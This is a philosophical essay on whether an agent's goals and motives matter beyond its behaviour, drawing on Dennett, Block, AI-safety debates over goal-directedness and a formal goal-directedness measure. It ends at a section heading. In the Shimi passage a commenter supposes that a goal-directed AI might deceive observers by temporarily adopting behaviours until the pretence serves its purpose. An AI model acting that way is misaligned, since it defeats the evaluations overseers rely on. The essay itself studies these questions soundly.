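# Goals, motives and behaviour: whether an agent's inner states matter when we predict and judge it

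## The question and the distinctions it needs

People explain and predict one another's behaviour by naming what they want, believe and intend. We can't observe these states in others directly, so we infer them from what people do and say. Philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, AI researchers have disagreed about how much the inferred states add. The question applies to any agent, meaning anything that acts, whether a person, an animal or a machine. Some hold that a good enough account of an agent's behaviour doesn't need to mention its goals and motives. Others think that without them we would predict behaviour badly and judge it even worse. The disagreement matters in practice to courts, which ask what a defendant meant to do, and to AI developers, who ask whether a system that behaves well in a test is pursuing the goals they hoped it would.

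In a simple example, Steve believes that a red light blinking before nine in the morning is a message from God that he has not been giving enough to charity. One observer knows about this belief and predicts that Steve will give more on a day when someone shows him such a light. A second observer knows nothing about Steve's religion, but she predicts the same thing because her records show that his donations have run 20 per cent higher on days with an early red light. If donations on such days are all that anyone wants to predict, the second observer is arguably better off, because only she can estimate the size of the increase.

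The first observer can make some predictions about cases that have not come up. Suppose a neighbour tells Steve that the light belongs to a faulty burglar alarm. The first observer, who knows what Steve took the light to mean, will expect the effect to fade, at least if Steve accepts the explanation. The second observer has no record of such a morning and no particular reason to expect a change.

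Both observers could also try to predict what Steve will say when someone asks why he gave. The first observer can already do this. The second can't if she recorded only donations. If she also recorded Steve's answers to questions about himself, she can predict that he will mention God and charity, even though nothing in her method need correspond to his belief. The more she records, the smaller the difference between the two observers becomes, and at some point it is hard to say what they still disagree about. Perhaps only the form of their models differs. Or perhaps the second observer now has a model of Steve's belief without calling it one, since it would be odd to insist that someone who can reliably predict everything Steve would report about his own mind knows nothing about it.

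### Three questions

Arguments about cases like Steve's often run three questions together.

- The predictive question: do an agent's inner states help us to predict what it will do, beyond what its behaviour already tells us?
- The constitutive question: is having a goal anything over and above behaving, or tending to behave, in a certain way?
- The moral question: do inner states change what is right, what deserves blame, or what people owe one another?

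The constitutive question is the least familiar of these. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, illustrates it with Brad, who acts jealously at little provocation. We would ordinarily guess that he does so because he feels jealous, though he might be practising for a part in a play. According to analytical behaviourism, a theory about what mental words mean, Brad's jealousy just is his tendency to act this way. Braddon-Mitchell thinks the most telling objection is that the theory rules out our ordinary guess. Nothing causes itself, so if the jealousy is the tendency, it cannot cause the tendency. Some work on AI starts instead from the idea that a goal is whatever causes the behaviour we associate with having one, which *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes and then questions.

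One case shows that the three questions can get different answers. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer 2010), a review of a book by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, describes a Mafioso who occasionally pays for his meal just because he feels like showing off, with no thought for his host's interests or entitlements. His motive matters for prediction, because the restaurant owner can expect payment when there is an audience to impress but shouldn't count on it otherwise. On the moral question, Scanlon holds that the Mafioso acts permissibly, because he owes only the money and has paid it, but shows his host no genuine respect. The case leaves the constitutive question open. Someone could accept the predictive and moral answers whether they think wanting to show off is just a pattern of paying when watched or a state inside the man that produces the pattern.

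The predictive and moral questions also interact, which is one reason people confuse them. Scanlon grants that intentions have what he calls predictive significance. If I break a promise to harm you, my intention may affect what follows from the breach and give you reason to worry about what I will do next. An intention can then bear on whether an act is permissible, but only through the likely consequences. So an argument that seems to show that motives matter morally in themselves may show only that they help us foresee harm.

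*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a recent paper on AI, brings all three questions into a single argument. It proposes tests that intervene in a system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. The paper claims that this distinction matters both for safety and for who should be responsible for outcomes. Both claims may well be true, but each needs its own argument, since a test could settle whether a mechanism exists without changing who is responsible.

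### Goal, motive, intention and black box

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent's actions are directed at bringing about. This definition leaves open the constitutive question of whether the directedness is a fact about behaviour or about inner structure. A motive is the consideration or desire that moves an agent to act. An intention is what an agent is set on doing or bringing about by an action, as opposed to what it merely foresees. A dentist who drills a tooth foresees that it will hurt but does not intend the pain, and would not regard the drilling as a failure if the patient felt nothing.

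On a red-light morning, Steve's intention is to give money, his goal may be to keep a local shelter open, and his motive is the message he thinks he has received. His sister could share that goal and give to the same shelter because she once slept there. Goals and motives are not perfectly distinct, since when a desire for some outcome moves a person, that outcome is usually also the person's goal.

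Treating a system as a black box means describing it only by its inputs and outputs, with no claim about what happens inside. A short online exchange debated how far this approach can go. It began when sbenthall (2014) claimed in *prediction and capacity to represent* that an agent is predictable only to the extent that we can observe it and know its internal structure. Commenters offered counterexamples. We can know that birds will migrate at certain times of the year without knowing anything about their insides. One driver knew that the pedal makes the engine go and that skipping oil changes breaks things. He said that almost nothing his car did could surprise him, although he could not have repaired the engine.

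Another commenter made a better point on sbenthall's side, arguing that statistics are enough only for an onlooker. Anyone who means to interact with an agent is intervening, and needs to know what causes what. The reply was that a causal model of which inputs produce which outputs is still not a model of the internals. If Steve's second observer wants to raise his donations by showing him a light, she has to know that the light makes the difference, rather than the early hour at which he sees it. She can find that out by varying one and holding the other fixed, without asking what Steve believes. A black-box account can therefore include causes as well as correlations.

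### Observed and complete behaviour

Observed behaviour is what an agent has done. Complete behaviour is what the agent would do in every possible situation, including those that never occur.

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, a 2018 essay by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One takes the rules as input and uses the minimax algorithm, which looks ahead through the possible continuations and picks the move that guarantees the best result against an opponent who plays optimally. The other looks up its move in a table with an entry for every board. Both programs play identically under the normal rules. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays optimally, but the table supplies the same moves as before and loses to almost anyone. Shah concludes that when we say an agent is pursuing a goal, we mean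 to predict what it will do in new circumstances.

The two programs' observed behaviour was identical, but their complete behaviour also includes what they would do under rules nobody had tried, and there they differed. A programmer could add a second table for the reversed game and a third for another variant, each removing a situation in which the programs behave differently. If the tables eventually covered every such situation, no prediction about behaviour could distinguish the programs, and any remaining question about which one "really" has a goal would be purely constitutive.

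Computer science has exact cases of this kind. A deterministic finite automaton is a simple abstract machine with exactly one next state for each input, while a nondeterministic one may have several. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* uses the example of a deterministic machine that emulates a nondeterministic one. Such a machine is nondeterministic if we classify it by behaviour and deterministic if we classify it by mechanism. Nobody finds this puzzling for automata, but with goals people tend to feel that one of the two classifications must be the true one.

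Most disputes over whether "only behaviour matters" depend on which behaviour the speaker means. If the speaker means complete behaviour, the claim is close to a truism for prediction, because a list of everything an agent would do in every situation already contains every prediction about what it will do. For example, if a man would act identically in all situations and at all times whether he was furious or only pretending, the difference could not matter to someone who just wants to know whether he will throw a punch. The usual objection is that nobody could ever know this about anyone, and that a concept of anger designed for so remote a case may serve us badly in ordinary ones. That objection concerns what we can find out from a limited sample and which concepts help us do so, so it does not refute the claim about complete behaviour. If the speaker means observed behaviour, the claim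 is a strong one, and the tic-tac-toe case is a counterexample to it.

The distinction also makes sense of a position that can otherwise look inconsistent. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, the researcher Adam Shimi argues that what we care about in goal-directedness (the degree to which a system's behaviour is, or is produced by, the pursuit of a goal) is a range of possible behaviours. He also thinks that checking for it will probably require knowing the system's structure, because that is the only tractable way to find out what the system will do. He rejects the label of behaviourist because his preferred approach, Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, predicts a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A commenter raised the possibility that a goal-directed system might deceive observers by temporarily adopting any behaviour it was physically capable of. Its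 observed behaviour could then be nearly worthless as evidence. Its complete behaviour, which we cannot observe, would still reveal the deception, because it includes what the system would do once the pretence had served its purpose.

### Screening off

Learning one fact can make another uninformative. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a garden sprinkler that is more likely to run at night and makes the pavement slippery when it runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sprinkler runs on 80 per cent of nights and 10 per cent of days, and that the pavement is slippery 90 per cent of the time when it is running and 5 per cent when it is not. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73 per cent. By day the same calculation gives about 14 per cent. But someone who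 can see the sprinkler running should say 90 per cent at any hour. The sprinkler is said to screen off the time of day from the state of the pavement, because once we know whether it is running, the time of day no longer changes our estimate.

An action, in the same way, screens off a motive from an outcome if, once we know the action, the motive tells us nothing more about the outcome:

P(outcome | action, motive) = P(outcome | action)

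The bar means "given". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* defines the term, which comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, as conditional independence. In the present case that gives

P(outcome and motive | action) = P(outcome | action) × P(motive | action)

and dividing both sides by P(motive | action), provided it is not zero, yields the first formula.

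Whether an action screens off a motive depends on the outcome in question. Once the Mafioso has put the full amount on the table, the owner can learn nothing more from his motive about whether tonight's bill has been settled. The owner may still learn a good deal from it about next week's bill, because a taste for showing off can affect next week's conduct in ways that don't depend on tonight's payment. The formula also doesn't address the moral question, since it relates probabilities and contains no term for what anyone deserves. There is dispute about how often actions screen off motives from the outcomes people care about.

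### Behaviourism

In psychology, the black-box view took the form of behaviourism, which flourished from about the 1920s until the rise of cognitive science around 1960. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913), John B. Watson made "the prediction and control of behavior" psychology's theoretical goal and denied that introspection was an essential part of its methods. B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, did not deny that inner states exist, but objected that "they are not relevant in a functional analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*). He reasoned that if the environment fixes what happens inside an organism, and what happens inside fixes the behaviour, then a lawful relation connects environment and behaviour directly, and facts about what happens inside cannot alter that relation.

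Critics answered that behaviour depends on how a person represents the environment. Someone who has been rewarded for years for pointing at ice cream will not point at it if he does not recognise it, or if he wants to hide it from others. Skinner could reply that the recognition and the wish to hide it also come from the person's history. The strength of that reply depends largely on whether anyone could describe this history without mentioning what the person took things to be.

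## What having a goal consists in: a pattern in behaviour or a structure inside

Skinner thought psychology could leave out beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted to keep them, but he held that the right pattern of behaviour is enough for a system to have them. His opponents think a goal must be something inside the system that produces the behaviour, and that a system could behave exactly as if it had a goal without having one.

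### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, thinks that what people believe is an objective matter, but that we can detect it only by adopting a certain strategy for predicting behaviour and seeing how well it works. His position draws on two views that are usually thought incompatible. On the first, whether a woman believes there is milk in the fridge is a fact about what is inside her, like whether she has a virus, and outsiders can only guess at it. On the second, it is more like whether she has style, and the answer depends on who is asking and why.

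He compares three strategies. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what a thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will do what its makers designed it to do, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. (If somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, we have to go back to physics.) The intentional stance has four steps:

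1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett gives rules for working out what a system ought to believe and want. For beliefs, we attribute to it every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. For desires, we start with survival, food, comfort and the like, and add whatever the system believes will help it get them. False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation, so an observer would have to learn something about Steve's religion before attributing to him his view of the red light. We also start by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and assume less rationality as the case requires.

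The strategy works on people almost all the time. In one of Dennett's examples, a woman answers the telephone, checks that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks the caller to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but he would have to calculate every turn and near-collision along the route.

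The strategy of attributing beliefs and desires also works, to some extent, on thermostats and apple trees. We could even describe a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew what it would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the strategy gives us predictions that we often have no other practical way of getting.

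The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a worry about the word "practical". Sufficiently clever Martians could predict us from physics as easily as an engineer predicts a thermostat, so we might count as having beliefs only from the point of view of observers who know less physics. Dennett disagrees. Suppose the Martians predict every finger movement of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 General Motors shares. If that is all they see, they miss the fact that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that this is a fact about the world, and that we need beliefs and desires to describe it.

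jbkjr (2021) interprets Dennett differently in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary written for AI researchers. He accepts that the patterns are objective but holds that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent. On this reading, a system would no longer look like an agent to us if we understood it perfectly. Dennett admits that his presentation has sometimes invited such a reading, but he wants to discourage it. He would find it intolerable if the same creature were a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one.

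He concludes that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. He separates this from the claim that each belief corresponds to a state of the brain with parts arranged roughly like the words of a sentence. He thinks some version of the claim about the brain will probably turn out true, because a creature as versatile as a human being has to cope with a vast range of situations using a finite brain, and language is our only model of a system compact enough to do that. But someone could doubt the claim about the brain without doubting that people have beliefs.

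Dennett thinks the behavioural test severely constrains what a genuine believer can be like inside. The state inside a simple thermostat could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As an engineer gives the thermostat eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it can do fewer other tasks unaltered. The constraint comes from what it takes to produce the behaviour and isn't part of the definition of a believer.

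Rohin Shah raised a difficulty in a comment on jbkjr's summary. People who argue that AI is dangerous often predict that a system will do something unprecedented, even cause human extinction, because it has the wrong goal. If having a goal only means that we can predict the system well by taking the intentional stance, we need some further reason to expect those predictions to stay accurate in circumstances nobody has observed. jbkjr answered that we can require the predictions to hold in new circumstances, but accepted that we would need assumptions about the system's mechanics to know when they will. Shah agreed. Dennett's definition is consistent with this, since "reliably predictable" can be a claim about behaviour in all circumstances, but our evidence for applying it comes from the behaviour we have observed.

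### Shimi's argument from safety

Adam Shimi took a view close to Dennett's and tried to prove it. Before writing *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he had published an argument that goal-directedness belongs to behaviour and not to internal structure. He started from what AI safety researchers wanted the concept for. They wanted to know whether less goal-directed systems would be safer, and whether such systems could be competitive, meaning roughly as good at their tasks as goal-directed ones. From there he argued as follows:

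- Safety and competitiveness depend only on a system's behaviour.
- A concept that we use to predict them should therefore depend only on behaviour too. Otherwise two equally safe and equally competitive systems could differ in goal-directedness, and the prediction would break down.
- So two systems with the same complete behaviour are equally goal-directed, even if one contains a big lookup table and the other a little man.

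Shimi noticed that he was relying on a further assumption, which a little notation makes clearer. Let *g* stand for how goal-directed a system is, *s* for how safe and competitive it is, and *f* for the rule by which we predict one from the other:

s = f(g)

The argument assumes that *f* never gives the same *s* for two different values of *g*. If so, we can recover *g* from *s*, and since *s* depends only on complete behaviour, *g* must as well. If two degrees of goal-directedness can go with the same *s*, the conclusion doesn't follow. The assumption is hard to believe. A pocket calculator and a chess program may be equally safe and equally good at their jobs, but we wouldn't infer from this that they are equally goal-directed.

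Nobody in the discussion seriously disputed that safety depends on behaviour, but Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, disputed that goal-directedness must therefore be defined by behaviour. We like to know whether people are angry partly because it helps us tell whether they are safe to be around. Yet two equally angry people can differ in how dangerous they are, perhaps because one of them is tired and goes to bed instead of starting a fight. An inner state can help predict behaviour without fully determining it, so *s* is not a function of *g* alone. Shimi admitted that his argument probably failed, but he still wanted to say that two systems with the same behaviour are equally goal-directed.

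John Wentworth, also an AI researcher, objected that the inference was invalid whatever one thinks of anger. Even if a system's safety depends only on its behaviour, the things we use to predict safety needn't depend only on behaviour. Similarly, whether a patient has a fever depends only on her temperature, but doctors can predict fevers from infections, which are not defined by temperature. Wentworth thought Shimi had the causal order wrong, because goals cause behaviour, and behaviour makes a system safe or dangerous. If so, someone who knew a system's complete behaviour could judge its safety without knowing its goals. But the goals would still be causes of that behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour.

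Wentworth's reply refutes the argument but doesn't show that its conclusion is false, and he said he was quite open to a behavioural definition. His reply also assumes that goals cause behaviour. A follower of Dennett would agree that the husband bought wine because he wanted to please his boss, but would say that this explanation places the purchase in a larger pattern and need not refer to a separate item in his head. Whether fitting such a pattern is enough to make the goal a cause is much the same question as whether a goal is a pattern in behaviour or a structure inside the agent.

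Shimi accepted most of what Wentworth said, but he disagreed that the main reason to study goals is that humans have them and AI systems are supposed to do what humans want. He replied that his own questions were about the AI systems.

He also kept a distinction that holds even though the argument fails, between defining goal-directedness and computing it for an actual system. For the definition, we may imagine knowing the system's complete behaviour and having unlimited computing power. The internal structure matters only for the computation. He thought it was a mistake, one he had made himself, to look for the definition inside the machine.

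Ngo's best example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go by searching through many possible games and picking moves that do well in a lot of them. Its value network, the component that evaluates positions, can also play very good Go without any search. An observer would find it hard to tell from the games that the two work differently, but someone who knew this could better predict their moves in positions that had never come up. This is consistent with Shimi's view, because if the two ever choose different moves, their complete behaviour differs, and knowing about the search is a good way to find out where.

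By this point they were disagreeing about which concepts are worth having. Ngo couldn't see how anyone, without using an infinite lookup table, would build two generally intelligent systems that behaved the same but didn't do basically the same thinking. He compared Shimi to someone who tells a rocket engineer that her concept of length is no good unless it works at the speed of light. Shimi replied that people could learn a lot about goal-directedness from behaviour alone, though he now thought his case was far less settled than he had assumed. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* he added that even a structural definition would have to pick out structures that make a system behave in certain ways, so someone would still have to work out what those ways are. He said he might be wrong if nobody managed to formalise them.

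### A robot that shoots at blue things

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a machine that rolls forward, sweeps its camera across the scene and fires a laser wherever the amount of blue in the image passes a threshold. Anyone who watched it for a while would say its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. To reduce the amount of blue, the robot should shoot the projector. Instead it fires through the hologram, and does so every time it enters the room. Next he imagines someone fitting the robot with a lens that makes blue look yellow and yellow look blue. The robot does nothing to prevent this, and afterwards it shoots at yellow things. Adding a side module with human-level intelligence would make no difference if the module could not alter the program. The module might have concluded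 from watching itself that its goal was to reduce the amount of blue, and it might now be horrified, but the robot would keep shooting at yellow things.

Alexander concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". A utility function scores outcomes by how good they are, and a utility-maximizer acts to get the highest score. We could still say the robot has a goal by attributing a more complicated one to it, such as minimising whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting, where a statistician fits a curve that passes through every data point but doesn't help predict the next one. If anyone had a goal, it was the robot's makers, who perhaps wanted to stop terrorists in blue uniforms.

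The story is a weaker objection to a behavioural definition of goals than it looks, because the robot's complete behaviour includes what it does when faced with the hologram and the lens. Dennett could say that the intentional stance predicted the robot's behaviour well in ordinary surroundings but badly in these situations, which is a reason to deny that it ever wanted to minimise blue.

Wei Dai described a harder case in a comment on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. His robot behaves exactly as Alexander's does but works differently. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and predicts that any blue cell it shoots at will turn some other colour. Its utility function counts blue cells as bad. This robot has an explicit goal and chooses its actions by predicting their results. It still fires through holograms, because its model of the world contains only coloured cells and cannot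 represent one object projecting another.

If goals are internal structures, Dai's robot has one and Alexander's has none, although no test of their behaviour could tell them apart. But we could find the part of a machine that functions as its goal and still not know which state of the world, if any, the machine is aiming at. Dai asked what his robot "actually wants", given that the world is not a grid of coloured cells, and nobody had a good answer. One commenter guessed that the robot wants whatever action will leave the fewest blue cells according to its current model, and added that this probably matches no coherent utility function over the real world.

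### A machine that looks up every reply

Both of these robots are very simple. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block constructed a similar case for something as complicated as human conversation. He defended what he called psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He rejected the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says.

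To build Block's machine, a very large team of programmers goes through every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number because English has a finite number of words. They pick out all the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and record them on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with it, chooses one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences, chooses one and types its fourth. It continues in this way for the hour.

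The machine has a sensible reply to whatever the interrogator says, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block would call Martians intelligent even if they processed information very differently from us. But his verdict on the machine would be the same if the tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because the machine would still only be searching a list.

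Such a machine could never exist, or so it seems. Block considers an estimate on which there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words and an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them. That makes

(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup>

strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine need only be logically possible. The view he is attacking concerns what the concept of intelligence amounts to, and one coherent counterexample refutes a claim of that kind, however far-fetched it is. He adds that a smaller version might not be so far-fetched. The programmers could store the conversations as a branching tree so that shared openings appear only once. They could also keep to Basic English, which has 850 words, or imitate the many people who would get bored and start to ramble. But he concedes that such tricks only postpone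 the explosion in numbers.

That answer works against anyone who is defining a word, but less clearly against Dennett, who responded to an early version of the paper in 1978. According to Block, Dennett favoured amending the definition so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block pointed out that this puts a condition on the processing, and so concedes that psychologism is right. He also thought the condition would classify some systems wrongly. A trimmed-down version of his machine might count as intelligent if a system only has to put off the explosion for long enough, and human beings might not count if it has to avoid the explosion altogether.

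Dennett's position in *True Believers* avoids this problem because he takes rich inner organisation to follow from the behaviour, not to be part of what having beliefs means. But he would then have to call a lookup table a true believer if it somehow behaved exactly like a person.

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but denies that its inner workings are the reason. He holds that its linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, and that the example therefore supports a version of behaviourism. If he is right, the machine's complete behaviour was never the same as an intelligent speaker's.

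The machine as first described does behave differently from a person, since it can only type and knows nothing of events after the programmers finished recording. Block replied that an intelligent castaway would not know the news either. He also argued that an intelligent being could have senses that deliver only a finite number of distinguishable patterns in a given time, so programmers could in principle prepare a table for an entire robot, covering everything it might see and do. If that robot acted just as a person would in every situation, it is hard to see what fault anyone could find in its behaviour. Ben-Yami's objection is much stronger against the typing machine than against this robot.

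Block's verdict was about intelligence and may not apply to goals. If a table contained a winning reply to every move in some game, many people would feel sure that it wasn't thinking about the game, but much less sure that its moves weren't directed at winning. Those who think that wanting something requires having thoughts about it will probably say the table has no goal, while others may accept that it has a goal without having a mind.

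### What the structure would have to be

People who want to define goals by structure have to say which structure they mean. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls an agent goal-directed in the mechanistic sense if we can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. Honesty can likewise be defined behaviourally, as a tendency to tell the truth, or mechanistically, as valuing telling it. Dai's robot is mechanistically goal-directed, since we can point to its utility function and to the predictions it uses to choose a shot. Alexander's robot and Block's machine are not.

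*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* conjectures that, given complicated enough goals and varied enough environments, any agent that is goal-directed in its behaviour will also be goal-directed in its mechanism. If so, the two definitions would rarely differ on any agent we are likely to meet. But the essay leaves open whether an assortment of rules of thumb could reliably achieve complicated goals in many environments.

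*General agents contain world models* (2025) pursues a related idea with formal definitions. It treats an agent as a rule that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. A bounded agent has a failure rate δ and a maximum depth *n*, where depth measures how complex a goal is. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must satisfy

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

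If δ is 0.1, for instance, the agent must succeed at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent. The paper's title states its conclusion about what is inside such agents. However, the definition covers only what the agent does, so a large enough lookup table could also satisfy it. "Contain" in the title must therefore mean something that would be true of the table too. A result of this kind can show that information about the world must be present somewhere in a capable agent, but not that the agent has a goal in one place and an optimisation process in another.

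Animal psychologists have long used experiments to distinguish goals from habits. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes one in which a rat learns to find water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat, after minimal training, stops going to the old place, psychologists take this as evidence that a representation of the goal guided it. A rat acting from habit would keep going there. The paper also emphasises that goals combine. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and wants to avoid injury can plan to run it uninjured, with that as a single goal. Merging separate plans for the two goals wouldn't give the same result, since the best way to avoid injury might be to stay at home. In both examples, the evidence for an inner representation is behaviour in situations where a simpler mechanism would lead to different actions.

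Other definitions rely on interventions. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* looks for mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal, and applies its framework to a continuum from simple physical systems to organisms and AI. A thermostat and a marble in a bowl show what such a test might look for. If we open a window, the thermostat brings the room back to 20 degrees, and if we push the marble, it rolls back to the bottom. We can also turn the thermostat's dial to 15, and the same machinery will then work towards the new temperature. The marble has no dial, and although we could reshape the bowl, counting its shape as a stored "goal" would mean that almost anything that settles down has a goal.

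*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) warns against treating what a large language model writes as evidence that it has goals, because developers train such models to mimic human behaviour, and human text is full of people pursuing things. The paper proposes tying the appearance of a goal to an actual state in the model's computations. It takes its criterion for that state from Cohen and Levesque (1990), who argued that an agent needs to sustain a goal while pursuing it and drop it on achieving it or recognising that it is impossible. Researchers can test for this, and an internal state that stayed the same after the task was finished would be a poor candidate for a goal.

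All of these definitions require interpretation, since even a researcher who finds a stored state must decide which goal it represents. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that behavioural and mechanistic approaches both have trouble distinguishing a goal from a more specific version of it.

### When the complete behaviour is the same

Even if two systems behave identically in every situation, as the tic-tac-toe programs do once the tables cover everything, there is still a little more to argue about than the word "goal".

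We first have to settle where the system ends. A completely paralysed person has almost no behaviour, but nobody concludes that she has no goals. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar draws the boundary around the brain instead of the body. He argues that any artificial brain whose outputs depend on its inputs as yours do would have the same beliefs and other cognitive properties as you, whatever happens in between. He tests this with a body controlled by an enormous set of spreadsheets, which is similar to Block's machine. Pelczar thinks that the spreadsheets have a mind. Most functionalists, who think that minds depend on how a system's parts are organised, would deny this, even though they would agree with him about everything the system would do.

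Whether something counts as goal-directed can also depend on where we draw its boundary. In a comment on jbkjr's essay, Chris Leong imagines a metal ball that seems to pursue goals because a magnet controls it. The ball alone is not a goal-directed system, though the ball and magnet together may well be.

Whether two programs have the same complete behaviour also depends on what counts as a situation. If someone edited a single line of the minimax tic-tac-toe program so that it treated a loss as a win, it would play to lose every game. Editing a single entry in the other program's tables, even when they are complete, would change only one move. If we count such editing as a situation, the programs never had the same complete behaviour. If we don't, two systems can have the same complete behaviour and still respond very differently to being altered. In that case, Shimi's premise that safety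 depends only on behaviour needs a qualification, at least for systems that people keep modifying after they start using them.

Many people think their own desires are more than a pattern that others find useful, because they can feel those desires. jbkjr suggests that introspection is a case of the intentional stance, in which one part of the mind ascribes beliefs and desires to the rest. This is speculation about psychology, and even if it is correct, it doesn't show that Dennett is right, since the part doing the ascribing might be right or wrong about some state that exists elsewhere in the brain.

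## Inferring a goal from behaviour

Whatever a goal turns out to be, we mostly have to infer it from what an agent does. Machine learning researchers have formulated this as a mathematical problem and proved how much behaviour can reveal about a goal under various assumptions. The most important assumption is about how good the agent is at getting what it wants.

### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

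In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They pick a utility function, work out how an agent pursuing it would act, and calculate how much better this predicts the system's choices than a guess that treats every option as equally likely.

In their example, a mouse stands between two places where there might be cheese. It can tell whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and it goes one way or the other. Suppose the utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. This doesn't yet tell us how a mouse that wants cheese will behave, because the mouse might be clumsy. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence, and for each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the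 mouse. For a single choice, these behaviours have the form

π<sub>β</sub>(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ<sub>d′</sub> exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

Here π<sub>β</sub>(d | s) is the probability of action *d* in situation *s*, and E[U | d, s] is the utility we would expect from that action. The number β stands for competence. At zero the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it goes for the cheese more and more reliably. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

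MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>β</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ log π<sub>β</sub>(D | S) − log(1/n) ]

where π is the mouse's actual behaviour, *n* is the number of options, and E<sub>π</sub> is an average over what the mouse actually does. (If there are several decisions, we add up the terms for each.) With logarithms to base 2 the score comes out in bits, and the uniform guess contributes log(1/2) = −1.

- A mouse that always reaches the cheese fits an infinite β, which predicts its choice with certainty. The score is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit.
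- A mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time fits a β of about 0.69. The average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.72, so the score is about 0.28 bits.
- A mouse that reaches it half the time fits a β of zero. The prediction is no better than the uniform guess, and the score is 0.

The second mouse gets little more than a quarter of the full score because, even if we assume it wants cheese, we are still quite uncertain about its next move. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score reflects how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident. Anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative whenever the mouse does worse than chance.

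The score also depends on what the utility function can be about. If it can be about the agent's own actions, any agent that acts predictably gets the maximum score, because we can posit a utility function that rewards it for doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. But if the utility function leaves out what the agent is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

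They also tried the measure on a simulated agent in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the goal area, the agent's score for the true reward fell, because more ways of moving around the grid would have done well anyway. When they had a computer search for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the true reward, for which they had optimised it.

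The measure can also fail to distinguish means from ends. Suppose a student can influence her career only through an exam result. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the measure is at least as high for the intermediate step as for the final outcome. A high value for the exam result therefore doesn't show that she cares about the exam for its own sake.

### Recovering a reward from choices

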